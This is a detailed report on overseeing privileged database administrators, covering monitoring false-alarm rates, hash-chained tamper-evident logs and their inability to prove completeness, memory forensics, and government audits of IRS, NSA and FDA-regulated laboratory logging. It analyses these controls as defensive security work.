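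In general, if a share p of statements is misuse, the tool catches a share d of the misuse, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the chance that an alert is true is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here the base rate p is one in 300 million and the false-alarm rate f is one in 10,000. The detection rate d is already 1, so better detection cannot help. For half the alerts to be true, the tool could wrongly flag only about one statement in 300 million.

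Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer intrusions generally. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. He doubted that detectors could reach the lower rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions, and he expected security staff to learn to ignore the alarms. His assumptions are more favorable to detection than the bank's, because they include two intrusions every day.

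These calculations treat each statement separately, which may be too pessimistic. One faulty overnight job might cause thousands of identical false alerts, and an analyst could dismiss them together. A tool can also judge a user's whole day instead of each statement. *Sampling High Throughput Data for Anomaly Detection of Data-Base Activity* (Grushka-Cohen, Sofer and colleagues, 2016) reports 1,901 users in 24 hours of data from a working system. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of these users each day, it would produce about 19 false alerts a day, or 570 a month. That is far fewer than 30,000, although the error rate is a hundred times higher. But judging whole days makes it easy to miss a single improper read among ordinary queries.

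### What narrow rules gain and lose

The bank could instead write a narrow rule that raises an alert whenever one of its 20 administrators reads the customer table directly. Suppose this happens ten times a day, and one of the 300 reads in a month is improper. The rule then raises 299 false alerts and one true one. If nine out of ten legitimate reads match an approved repair request and the tool discards those alerts, about 30 false alerts remain. That is roughly one a day, few enough for somebody to ask the administrator about each.

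Oracle recommends a filter of this kind so that authorised direct connections do not raise alerts. The filter would also discard an improper read by a DBA who had an approved reason to access the same table that day.

Narrow rules work best when the activity they watch for is already rare. The Reserve Bank of India, whose rules Oracle quotes, tells banks to allow direct changes to a database only in urgent cases and with authorisation. At a bank that follows this rule, every direct change should trigger an alert. Limits on volume can also work well for ordinary users. In an example from Wheatman, a call centre employee who normally opens about 50 customers' records a day opens thousands. Such a limit is harder to set for DBAs, because maintenance often involves reading whole tables.

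A narrow rule misses any person or table it does not name. A rule about DBAs would not have covered the Akhters at Opexus, who were engineers, and a rule about the customer table does not cover a copy under another name. Staff at the company with 70,000 SAP tables did not know which ones to list. The lists also go out of date. Grushka-Cohen and colleagues report that organisations rarely change their policies because this takes a lot of manual work, so somebody who moves to a more sensitive job may remain unwatched.

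They tested how much this matters by simulating 200 users over 3,000 periods, with the system able to watch only 20 users at a time. At random moments, a user's behaviour changed for 200 to 300 periods, as if the user had begun to abuse their access or somebody had stolen their account. The results compare each strategy with the same detector watching all 200 users.

| Whom the system watched | Share of anomalies caught |
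|---|---|
| The same 20 users, chosen at the start as the riskiest | 8% |
| 20 users chosen at random each period | 88% |
| 16 of the riskiest and 4 at random | 67% |

The low figure for the fixed list is unsurprising, since it covered only a tenth of the users and the anomalies could affect anybody. The list will do better if most misuse comes from the people on it. The simulation also favours random watching because each anomaly lasts so long. Over 200 periods, the system would check a given user about 20 times, but it would have only a 10% chance of catching misuse that lasted one period. The mixed strategy still seems sensible. It kept most of the benefit of random watching, and it captured more of the riskiest activity than the fixed list did because it could detect when a user had become risky.

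### Whether anyone has measured detection

There appears to be no published independent measurement of how much misuse DAM products detect in live use. Part of the reason, according to Grushka-Cohen and colleagues in 2016, is that organisations prefer not to admit to attacks on their databases, so researchers do not know which anomalies in the data were real attacks. Their 2019 paper adds that the logs are confidential and omit whatever the monitoring policy did not select. Confirming one suspicious event also requires a manual investigation.

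Researchers therefore use artificial data. In the 2016 paper, a simple detector watched 1,000 simulated users and found 57% of the anomalies, and 64% of its alerts were true. The detector was built to compare ways of sampling, so its results are weak evidence about any real product, but they illustrate Axelsson's point well. One observation in 100 was an anomaly. If it had been one in 100,000, the same detector would still have found 57% of the anomalies, but only about 0.2% of its alerts would have been true.

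A newer study, *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues, 2025), reports much better results. The researchers trained language models to recognise which user or group a query came from. Their method flags a query if it looks like somebody else's or is not typical enough of the user who sent it. The best model reached about 97% to 98% on both precision (the share of alerts that are true) and recall (the share of cases found). However, the researchers generated the queries themselves, partly from a simulated database with three groups of users, and trained the models on equal numbers of queries from each user. In live traffic, where misuse is very rare, precision would probably be far lower.

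The method also depends on everybody behaving properly while the model is learning. Sullivan had been stealing from Certegy for years, and a system installed halfway through might have learned his thefts as part of his normal work. The method has little to detect when a DBA misuses data through the sort of query he runs every day.

The closest thing to a field measurement is Lane's 2011 remark that he had seen tools at customers' sites capture as little as 30% of the result codes, which show whether a query succeeded. This was one analyst's experience of the worst cases, and he thought many of the same tools captured the queries themselves well. A bank could measure its own system by asking a trusted tester to run harmless but improper queries without warning the people who read the alerts. Even if they caught all 30 queries in such a test, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as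 10%, and the test would cover only the kinds of misuse the tester had thought of.

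## Can tamper-evident logs or forensic traces make up for a record that was never written?

The bank's logs and monitoring tools all miss some of what its administrators do. Cryptographers have designed tamper-evident logs, which nobody can alter unnoticed, and at least one large vendor offers them as protection against dishonest administrators. These logs do very little about missing entries. Forensic researchers look for traces that a query leaves in a database's files and memory, whether or not anything logged it. These traces can reveal some unlogged queries, but they don't last long.

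### How a hash chain works

Most tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns any text or number into a short code called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

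Suppose the bank's log has five entries, each giving the number of a customer record that somebody opened. Real hashes run to dozens of digits, so this example uses a toy function that produces two-digit hashes. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record number and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

| Entry | Record opened | Hash | Hash if entry 3 becomes record 30 |
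|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 46 | 39 |
| 5 | 27 | 49 | 00 |

If a DBA changes entry 3 but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recalculates them gets 33 where the log has 34. If the DBA corrects that hash, the hash for entry 4 no longer matches, and correcting that one causes a mismatch at entry 5.

A DBA who recalculates all three hashes gets a consistent log that ends in 00 instead of 49. If he instead removes the last two entries, the remaining three still form a valid chain. A checker would accept either version unless someone outside the DBA's control had kept the latest hash, a practice called anchoring.

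Anchoring takes fewer resources than forwarding every entry to a collector, and the outside party learns nothing about the bank's customers. But a hash can only show that something has changed, so the bank needs a copy of the original entry to find out what it was.

### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

Now suppose the DBA opens a sixth record, number 50, directly, and the database writes no entry because the audit policy does not cover such reads. The log still has five entries, every hash is correct, and the last one is still 49, which matches the anchored copy.

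No improvement to the chain can fix this, because the chain can prove the log's integrity but not its completeness. If the DBA had not opened record 50 that day and everything else had been the same, the log would have contained the same five entries and therefore the same hashes. A checker who has only the log and the anchored hash cannot distinguish the two cases, so if he accepts the log when record 50 was not opened, he must also accept it when it was.

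Longer hashes and more frequent anchoring do not reveal an act that nobody logged, because every hash is calculated from the entries. Numbering the entries can show that somebody removed one, because its number will be missing, but an unlogged act never had a number and so leaves no gap.

Nissan makes a similar objection to one well-known scheme, calling it "ultimately useless" if a privileged user temporarily suspends logging. That is too harsh, because the chain still protects whatever the database wrote before and after the suspension. If the chain is anchored externally, it would also protect the entry that a current Oracle database writes when somebody changes the audit policy.

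### Designs for machines that an insider controls

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might eventually take over. The journal version is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). One of their examples is an electronic wallet that keeps its own log and only occasionally connects to a bank's computer.

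The two machines first share a secret key. The untrusted machine encrypts and authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with a hash of it and destroys the old one. Reversing the hash is impractical, so an attacker who takes over after entry 100 gets the key for entry 101 but cannot work out the earlier keys. He therefore cannot read the first 100 entries or forge replacements. He can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at the next contact.

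Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing can protect entries made after an attacker takes over the machine, because it will then write whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a printer. The scheme would be unnecessary if the untrusted machine had a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted one, because it could send each entry as it was made. A bank with a good log collector can already do this.

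The scheme protects logs better against intruders than against administrators. Entries logged before an intruder breaks in are safe, but a system administrator may have controlled the machine since it was installed, so there may be no safe entries.

Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg (2004), in *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs*, built a hash chain into a database. Their hypothetical attacker, Bob, eventually controls the database software, the operating system and the hardware. Only two outside services remain trusted: a notary, which certifies when it received a hash, and a validator, which later checks the database. Bob could also be an auditor, because the researchers had in mind Enron and WorldCom, where supposedly independent auditors had conspired with the companies.

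In this design, the database keeps every old version of a row, with hidden start and stop times, so the table serves as its own audit log. When a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) finishes, the database hashes the changed rows and links the result to the previous transaction's hash. About once a day, it sends the latest hash to the notary. To check the log, the validator reads the whole database, recalculates the chain and sends the result to the notary for comparison.

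In tests on simulated bank accounts, this mostly added between 9% and 16% to the running time, even though the researchers contacted the notary every five seconds instead of once a day. Daily contact adds less overhead, but someone who gained full control in the afternoon could presumably rewrite that day's transactions before the midnight hash went out. The validator could also tell from a mismatch only which day's records somebody had altered, not which transaction.

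This design can also detect changes to data that were never logged. If Bob bypasses the database software and edits a row in the file, he creates no log entry, but the row no longer matches its hash and the validator will detect the mismatch. A read changes no rows, so the validator cannot detect it. Snodgrass and colleagues quote a standard proposed by the researcher Peha, that audit records should contain "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Their design comes fairly close to meeting this standard for changes, but it does not cover reads.

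Microsoft brought the idea to a mainstream product, which its engineers presented in *SQL Ledger* (Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). Microsoft's *Ledger overview*, which covers SQL Server 2022 and later and Azure cloud databases, says the feature helps protect data from any high-privileged user, including DBAs.

According to Microsoft's *Ledger in SQL Server 2022*, the ledger covers rows that a transaction modifies. If a DBA at a bank snoops by only reading a customer's row, the ledger doesn't change, so it holds no evidence of the snooping. Even when someone does alter data, the ledger reveals the tampering only if someone checks the hashes. Vanhove (2026), in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, writes on Microsoft's own blog that many customers set up ledger tables but skip this check.

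Srivastava, Atre and colleagues (2019) made the checking automatic in *Verity*. Their system stores a hash of each row on a blockchain, a shared ledger that several parties maintain, and compares the row with that hash whenever somebody queries it through Verity. It should therefore detect an altered row the next time someone queries it, but if nobody does, the change could go unnoticed for years. Verity is designed to detect only what the researchers call active insider attacks, in which somebody tampers with data, and not passive ones, in which somebody improperly accesses or uses it.

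| Design | Attacker | What has to stay trustworthy | Does it cover reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Kelsey | Somebody who takes over the logging machine | A second machine, and the first one until the takeover | Only if a program writes an entry for each read |
| Snodgrass and colleagues | An intruder or insider with full control of the database server | The notary and the validator, and the server until the takeover | No |
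| Microsoft's ledger | Any privileged user, including DBAs | A copy of the latest hash that the attacker cannot change | No |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A DBA with full access to the server | Verity itself and enough of the blockchain's participants | No |

### The same weaknesses in two AI tools

Two AI tools from 2026 have some of these weaknesses, as the papers presenting them acknowledge. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens genome-editing plans, including those written by AI systems. The software allows a plan, refuses it or flags it for review, and keeps a hash-chained audit log.

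In the published version of BioFirewall, the same administrators control the log and the program that checks it, so they could shorten the log, or rewrite it and recalculate the chain. Ali and colleagues say that the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but "not a privileged rewrite". The software can add a secret key to the chain, which helps against someone who can write to the log but lacks the key. It can also check the log against a hash and an entry count held elsewhere, but whoever runs the software has to find a second party to hold them.

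*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for the information AI agents store between sessions. The log in its software is append-only "by code convention". The program contains no instruction to change or delete an entry, but anyone who can write to the ordinary database file that holds the log can alter it. Munirathinam plans to add a hash chain in a later version, and lists insider attacks on the log among the risks the format cannot prevent.

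The ledger databases do not record reads, but Memorywire logs every one (it calls them "recalls") so that an investigator can later see if somebody extracted a lot of data. Adding a hash chain with outside anchoring would protect those entries as well. But a system administrator who opened the file directly would bypass the recall function and leave no entry in the log.

### Comparing the log with another record

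Finding a missing entry requires information from outside the log. When money has moved, account balances can provide it. Snodgrass and colleagues mention a standard test in which deposits minus withdrawals should equal the change in total balances. If the log shows deposits of $900,000 and withdrawals of $700,000 but balances rose by only $150,000, the log is wrong by $50,000. Reads have no equivalent test, because looking at a record doesn't change any total.

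For reads, the bank has to reconcile its log with an independent record, such as a DAM tool's. It matches the two by time, account and statement, then investigates anything that appears in only one. A read that only the DAM tool captured may mean somebody narrowed the audit policy or suspended logging. Some mismatches will be harmless, because the two systems' clocks differ or their policies select different events, so the bank has to decide in advance what each record should contain.

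The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many reads both records missed. Suppose the native audit records 90 direct reads of the customer table in a month and the DAM tool records 80, with 72 reads in both. Together they contain 98 different reads. The native audit caught 72 of the DAM tool's 80, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all the reads, there were about 100 in total, so about two are in neither record. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again.

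This estimate assumes that each record misses reads at random and independently of the other. A DBA with something to hide will try to avoid both, and neither record will show what someone reads from a backup restored on another machine. The estimate is therefore useful for finding faults in the monitoring, but it probably understates deliberate misuse.

### Traces in files and memory

If no independent record exists, an investigator can look for physical traces. To answer a query, a database normally loads the relevant rows from disk into memory, where it may sort them or combine them with other rows, so even a read temporarily changes what is in memory.

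Nissan summarises work by Wagner and Rasin, two database forensics researchers, on traces in storage and memory. They and others reconstructed data from the raw pages of a database's storage. In 2020 they published a way to locate the main areas of memory in different database products, and showed that sensitive data can remain there in decrypted form. In 2023, together with Nissan, they reported that reading a whole table, using an index and joining tables each leave a recognisable pattern in memory. An investigator can compare those patterns with the log to look for activity that has no entry.

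Such a pattern indicates what kind of query ran. MemTraceDB, the tool that Nissan presented in 2025, tries to recover the text of the query and the user who ran it. An investigator first takes a snapshot, a copy of the memory that the running MySQL database is using, which was about 2.4 gigabytes in his tests. The tool then searches the snapshot for the names of four internal MySQL processes that appear in a fixed order and at fixed distances from one another. These serve as a landmark from which it can find three things:

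- each user's name, network address and most recent query;
- up to ten recent queries for each user;
- the "query stack", a shared list of the queries that all users have run.

The query stack does not contain users' names, so the tool matches it against each user's recent queries. In Nissan's example, Alice runs 30 queries and then Bob runs 10. The tool can directly assign Alice's last 10 queries and all of Bob's, and it infers that the other 20 were Alice's.

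A query can be in memory even if the audit policy did not select it for logging. If an investigator finds the DBA's read of record 50 there but not in the log, he has evidence of the read that a hash chain could not have provided, because a hash chain only protects entries that were logged.

### How much a memory snapshot can show

The query stack in Nissan's tests held only about 9,997 queries. He divides that number by the query rate to calculate how often to take a snapshot. With ten users, each limited to three queries a minute, the stack lasts 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours.

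A bank's database is much busier than that. At 50 queries a second, the stack would fill in about 200 seconds. The bank would need 432 snapshots a day, which would take up about a terabyte. Each snapshot takes about 20 seconds to make, so at more than about 500 queries a second, the stack would fill before a snapshot was finished.

When the stack was full in Nissan's tests, new queries kept replacing a single entry while the other 9,996 stayed the same. A late snapshot would therefore contain the oldest queries and the very latest, but few of those in between. Nissan had to clear the stored queries periodically, and the bank would have to do so after every snapshot.

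There is also little evidence so far about how well the method works. Nissan, the paper's only author, tested one version of one database product, MySQL 8.0.39, on virtual machines with artificial queries. The system became unstable with 40 or more simultaneous users, and a trial with 100 users produced a corrupted snapshot. In most experiments he could not assign every query to the right person. When two users worked at the same time and exceeded the limit, the tool listed all 9,997 queries under both names. If bank clerks worked through a shared service account, this method could not tell them apart either.

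Taking the snapshots normally requires control of the server. If the system administrator takes them, the bank depends on him again. If the database runs on a virtual machine, a separate team that runs the underlying hardware can copy the machine's memory from outside, independently of both the DBA and the server's own administrator. The bank would have to guard the copy closely, because it may contain customers' data in readable form. Nissan considers memory hard for an attacker to tamper with but notes that a restart can erase it, and administrators routinely restart servers.

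Continuous snapshots therefore look unrealistic for a busy database, but occasional surprise checks might be worthwhile. Suppose the bank's database handles 50 queries a second. Once an hour, at an unpredictable moment, an independent team clears the stack, waits 200 seconds and takes a snapshot. An unlogged read has about a 5.6% chance of falling within those 200 seconds. If a DBA makes 20 such reads in different hours, the team has about a 68% chance of capturing at least one, but somebody would still have to compare the snapshots with the log to detect it.

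## How fully do organisations carry out these controls?

None of these controls works until somebody installs it, connects it to the right systems and reads what it records. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from government auditors, who inspect agencies from the inside and publish what they find. Most of their findings on logging and privileged access fall under one of three headings:

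- inventory, where an organisation does not know that a system or a privileged account exists;
- coverage, where it knows about the system but receives no log from it, or an incomplete one;
- review, where the log arrives but nobody independent reads it.

These failures compound. If the bank has listed 90% of its systems, receives complete logs from 80% of the listed ones and reviews 70% of those logs, it is reviewing complete logs for only about half of its systems.

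### What the rules require

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Its guidance on separation of duties says that people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Another control requires agencies to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. On all but the least sensitive systems, only a selected subset of privileged users may manage the logging. NIST's standard set of controls requires the log to be kept on a separate machine only for the most sensitive systems.

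Contracts require shops and payment firms to follow PCI DSS 4, the card industry's security standard. They must log everything that anyone with administrative access does, copy the log promptly to a central server and review it daily. Only the responsible administrators may query stored card data directly, and everyone else must go through an application. The standard therefore relies on the log to hold DBAs to account for how they use their direct access.

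The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor give an opinion on those controls. The act does not mention databases, but auditors usually test who can change financial data and the programs that process it. A DBA who only reads customers' records does not change the accounts, so a company could pass this kind of audit without logging reads.

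### The NSA after Snowden

After Snowden's disclosures, few organisations had a stronger reason than the NSA to control their administrators. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of its 40 security initiatives. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven initiatives on privileged access that seemed to carry a higher risk, and visited four sites.

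| Initiative | Auditors' verdict in 2016 | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Carried out | Administrators now had defined levels of access |
| Count of system administrators | Carried out | The agency removed privileged access from people who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
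| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly carried out | It did not cover all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively carried out | It did not cover all their activities |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively carried out | Numbers rose after the agency made users reapply |
| Fewer data-transfer agents | Not effectively carried out | Numbers rose over the following year |

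Data-transfer agents are staff whom the agency allows to move files on removable media, such as USB drives.

Before the initiatives, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Director of National Intelligence's office a figure based on a manually kept spreadsheet, but it no longer had the spreadsheet when the auditors asked for it. Over the next few months it withdrew privileged access from some users and made them justify getting it back, which produced a usable baseline. But the agency reported this baseline as a reduction from its earlier, unsupported figure, and the number of privileged users then rose steadily.

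Much the same happened with the data-transfer agents. The old list was corrupted in the months before the breach, so the agency compared the number of new applications with an estimate it could not support and declared the initiative complete. The published audit blacks out the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the later increases were.

The agency's technology director replied that the agency had taken a "tactical and reactionary" approach because of the urgency after the breach, and that its layered measures had significantly reduced the risk. The director added that no organisation could eliminate insider threats, which the auditors accepted. Urgency is a good explanation for what the agency did in the summer of 2013, but a weaker one for why monitoring was still incomplete three years later. But the auditors deliberately chose high-risk initiatives, so four out of seven is not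 a fair estimate of how the agency did on all 40.

### Systems missing from the list

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the longest public record on audit trails. A 1997 law makes it a crime for its employees to look at taxpayers' records without authorisation. The agency requires every application that holds taxpayers' data or other personal information to send its audit trail to a central store, where investigators can search for improper access. These are mostly application-level audit trails, which should be relatively easy to produce because the application already processes its users' actions.

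*Most Internal Revenue Service Applications Do Not Have Sufficient Audit Trails* (2020) is an audit of the IRS by an independent watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The auditors first needed a list of applications to check, and three parts of the IRS gave them different ones. The office in charge of audit trails listed 155 applications in March 2019, the business units listed 167 in April, and the privacy office listed 48 in November. The auditors settled on 67 applications, including 28 that were on a list TIGTA's own investigators kept but not on the IRS's lists. Only one employee in the audit trail office updated its list, if time permitted.

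The IRS was still having trouble with its lists three years later. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Improved Audit Trail Collection* (2023) describes three inventories that often used different names for the same system. The auditors picked ten systems they could not match between two lists. The logging team was not tracking four of them, and those four were sending no audit trails to the central store.

In November 2024 the IRS moved the system that tracks its computers and phones to a cloud service. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, TIGTA reported in August 2026 that the central store had none of the system's required audit trail data. The staff who ran the store said they had not known that the system existed.

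Even a complete list of systems would not be enough, because sensitive data can end up where it does not belong. Under IRS rules, sites on SharePoint Online, a Microsoft service for sharing documents, should not hold tax information. TIGTA's *SharePoint Online Access and Security Controls Need Improvement* (2026) reports that seven of 20 sampled sites held tax or personal information. One contained nearly 2,000 tax return files and 725 Social Security numbers. The IRS had used a tool to scan for such files, but could not move it to SharePoint Online and had not replaced it. The agency is also building a central inventory of its data. By October 2025, it had brought 41 of 187 data repositories onto the platform for this inventory (TIGTA, 2026).

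Lists of people also go out of date, which is how Muneeb Akhter kept his access at Opexus. In February 2024, the watchdog TIGTA recommended in *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* that the IRS promptly remove the access of people who leave. MeriTalk reports that in 2025, 23 of 52 departing employees who had used their own phones or computers for work still had access to the programme that allowed this. The IRS removed their access a day after TIGTA raised the matter, and gave evidence that none of the 23 had used it to reach the agency's network after leaving.

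Inventory failures are a particular problem because they inflate the other figures. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems with sensitive data but has listed only 60. If 57 of the listed systems send logs and none of the unlisted ones do, it will report 95% coverage when the true figure is 57%. It can find this error only by checking sources other than its own list, such as purchase records, network scans or cloud bills.

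### Listed systems with missing logs

In the 2020 audit, the auditors checked what each of the 67 applications sent to the central store. Six (9%) sent complete and accurate audit trails. Another 30 sent deficient ones, which lacked details such as the user's network address, the taxpayer's number, or whether an action had succeeded. The remaining 31 sent nothing.

The IRS had known about the weakness since at least 1997, when it reported audit trails as a material weakness. TIGTA attributes the problem's persistence to a change of managers, the loss of contractors and a shortage of staff. The audit trail office had seven people working on the trails, five of whom had less than two years' experience. When the office identified a deficiency, the application's owner was supposed to record, within 60 days, a plan to fix it, but some plans came about three or more years late and others never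 appeared. Some owners said that the technology department kept refusing their requests to fix the code because it lacked money and had higher priorities than old applications.

Coverage has since improved a lot, at least by the agency's own count.

| Date | Systems sending audit trails | Systems that should have sent them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | Not reported |
| 2015 | 32 | Not reported |
| 2020 | 36, of which 30 sent deficient ones | 67 |
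| June 2023 | 231 | 356 |
| September 2023, according to the IRS | 318 | 319 |

The number of systems sending audit trails rose more than sixfold between 2020 and June 2023, but the share rose only from 54% to 65%, because the IRS had also identified far more systems that needed to send them. The last row is harder to interpret. The IRS decided that 37 of the 356 systems did not need application logging, and said it had connected all but one of the rest by the end of September. That figure is the agency's own, because TIGTA's auditors had finished their fieldwork in August.

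The 318 systems may also have been sending incomplete logs. TIGTA compared one day's audit trail files from seven systems, for 1 March 2023, with what had reached the central store. Four matched. For the other three, the central store was missing about 2% of 106,631 records, 51% of 3,493, and 23 of 49. When the IRS moved to a new central store in September 2022, its staff did not set up ten of 25 log servers to forward their data, and the gap lasted nine months. The IRS monitored whether files were being transmitted, but had never checked that all the records in them arrived.

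Seven systems are too few to estimate a rate, as the auditors point out. But the method needs few resources, and any organisation could copy it. It is a simple form of the reconciliation that the bank would need for its own logs, though it can only find records that the source system wrote.

Federal agencies also have to rate their logging on a four-level scale that the White House budget office introduced in August 2021, and they had two years to reach the top level. The IRS identified 702 separate requirements in the scheme. By May 2023 the Treasury had reported that the IRS was at the third level for its most important systems. TIGTA could not confirm this because the IRS had no way to show which systems met which requirements. A reported rating like this is therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison of the records.

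#### Privileged accounts outside the PAM system

Most of these figures concern ordinary users of applications. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examines privileged users of the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system with more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. IRS policy requires a privileged access management (PAM) system to manage and monitor every privileged account, but the PAM system managed none of the platform's 14 approved privileged accounts.

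The reason was that the platform runs in a cloud belonging to the Treasury Department, which keeps its own user directory, and the IRS's PAM system cannot manage accounts outside the IRS network. The platform's managers had recorded the problem in January 2024, and it remained unresolved when TIGTA reported in May 2026. The managers said that a Treasury security centre monitored the accounts, but the IRS could not provide evidence of this. TIGTA also found that somebody had logged in with a privileged account that nobody had approved, after an error in the manual approval process.

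In October 2025 the IRS introduced a dashboard so that its insider threat team could watch these accounts. TIGTA did not report that any administrator had misused the data. It checked the logs of ordinary users who had kept their access after losing permission, and found no unauthorised access to taxpayers' records.

Moving to the cloud caused a longer gap in SharePoint audit logs. The IRS began moving nearly 19,000 sites and network drives there in January 2022 but did not switch on the logs until October 2024, and doing so did not restore the missing 33 months of records. Of the 18,353 sites TIGTA reviewed, 52% relied on those logs to show who had given each user access. At three sites TIGTA tested, the IRS could not show why 415 of 479 users had access, or who had given it to them.

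### Logs that nobody reviewed

The Compliance Data Warehouse is a large IRS database for researchers. In September 2023 it had 1,173 users, 919 of whom could see data that identified people. According to TIGTA's *Compliance Data Warehouse Security Needs Improvement* (2024), the warehouse had been sending audit trails to the central store since August 2022, with all the required fields that applied to it.

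The review was much worse. One team was responsible for reviewing events that might need escalation in 141 IRS systems. When TIGTA asked about the warehouse in November 2023, it concluded that the team was not reviewing any of these events there. A manager blamed a miscommunication between the team and the warehouse's staff. The team had been reviewing some users' search queries in the warehouse since August. But its software could export only one event at a time, which slowed its work even on the systems it did review.

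Between March and July 2023, the central store also showed reviewers no logins to the warehouse, because a script was looking for a file under the wrong name. Searches covering more than 90 days gave incomplete results, for reasons the agency had not worked out by April 2024. The log entries existed throughout. This kind of fault is dangerous because a reviewer who sees no logins can't tell whether nobody logged in or the display is broken. TIGTA lists three of its five recommendations as still open, including the one about displaying logins accurately.

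Review can also fail when administrators check their own logs. Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management* describes a 2023 audit of an application that the Department of Justice runs and the IRS uses to manage its security compliance. The IRS administrators who could create users and turn their access on or off also reviewed their own audit logs. TIGTA judged this against the NIST catalogue and concluded that the IRS had not separated the administrators' duties effectively.

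The IRS defended the arrangement by saying that it classed these administrators as security specialists and that a Justice Department security officer also reviewed all the logs. The classification does not change what the administrators can do in the system. The officer's review matters more, because the administrators did not control him. However, when he found suspicious activity, the report went to those same administrators to investigate.

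There was also little evidence that the IRS did its share of the reviewing. The auditors asked for 13 log summaries from autumn 2022, and the agency could not produce seven of them. They compared one of the others with the application's own log. The summary had errors for two of the six users it listed, such as seven failed logins where the log had eight. In its response to TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Cyber Security Assessment* (2023), the agency said it documented its weekly reviews and included a security officer in them.

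### Administrator rights in drug laboratories

Drug companies are a useful comparison because they are private and a regulator inspects their records. Their laboratories test samples of each batch with instruments connected to a computer, which stores the results and usually keeps an audit trail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to ensure that only authorised people can change these records.

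Since the early 2010s the FDA has sent many public warning letters about laboratories that did not carry out these controls. Some describe analysts who could delete results or switch off the audit trail, because they had administrator rights on the computers that stored their own results or shared one administrator login. In some laboratories, inspectors found that staff had repeated a failed test until it passed and reported only the pass. Inspectors often discovered this by comparing the official results with other files left on the instrument's computer.

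The FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, suggests giving the administrator's role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. It also recommends reviewing the audit trail of changes to critical data before anyone approves the record.

The warning letters show that some private companies leave people in control of the record of their own work, even in an industry where a regulator can block their products. They do not show how common the problem is, because the FDA chooses many of its inspections by risk and writes letters only about serious violations. An analyst under pressure to release a batch also has a clearer motive to alter records than most DBAs have.

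### Are public bodies typical?

Unlike many companies, the IRS runs very old applications and depends on Congress for money. A five-week government shutdown coincided with the expiry of its interim rules on audit trails, although TIGTA found no harm from that lapse. A company with newer systems and more money could probably connect its logs faster.

However, the IRS also has the advantage of a specific law that protects its records and a permanent watchdog whose investigators use the audit trails themselves. They investigated 394 cases of unauthorised access in fiscal years 2017 to 2019. Few companies have an outside body that checks their logging so closely or returns to see whether they have fixed any problems. The NSA had ample technical skill and a severe breach to learn from, but its monitoring of privileged users was still incomplete.

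Reports on other public bodies suggest that the IRS is not unusual. USPS OIG's *Privileged Account Management*, an audit of the US Postal Service by its inspector general, found that managers had no comprehensive guidance for defining, identifying and managing privileged accounts. Without a definition, an organisation can't count these accounts reliably. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the IRS's accounts for Congress. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) identifies five new weaknesses in the IRS's controls, three of which GAO classes as access control problems. The IRS had also dealt with 14 of 30 earlier recommendations, so it is fixing problems, but slowly.

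Evidence from companies is thinner. In 2010 the Independent Oracle Users Group surveyed 430 of its members about database security. About three-quarters said that their organisation had no way to stop privileged users from reading or tampering with application data, or that they did not know of one. Oracle sponsored the survey and sells a product for this purpose, and members who chose to answer may have differed from those who did not. The figure also includes people who did not know, and a DBA may not know what the security team has installed, although he would probably notice if it blocked his own queries.

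The survey is 16 years old, and Oracle's default settings have improved since. But its results are consistent with what practitioners reported later, including the Oracle engineer who had often seen customers quietly disable Database Vault. The survey also measures something different from the IRS audits, because respondents described what their organisation could do, while TIGTA compared files. If the IRS had answered a survey in early 2023, it might honestly have said that the three systems with missing records were sending their logs.

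Nobody can therefore say whether companies do better or worse than the IRS on average, and applying its 9% or 65% to a particular company would be unwise. The kinds of failure probably apply to companies better than the rates do. The IRS lost track of logs when it moved systems to the cloud, when two departments kept separate directories, when experienced staff left, and when one team assumed that another was reading the entries. All of these can happen at a company without any administrator wanting to hide anything.

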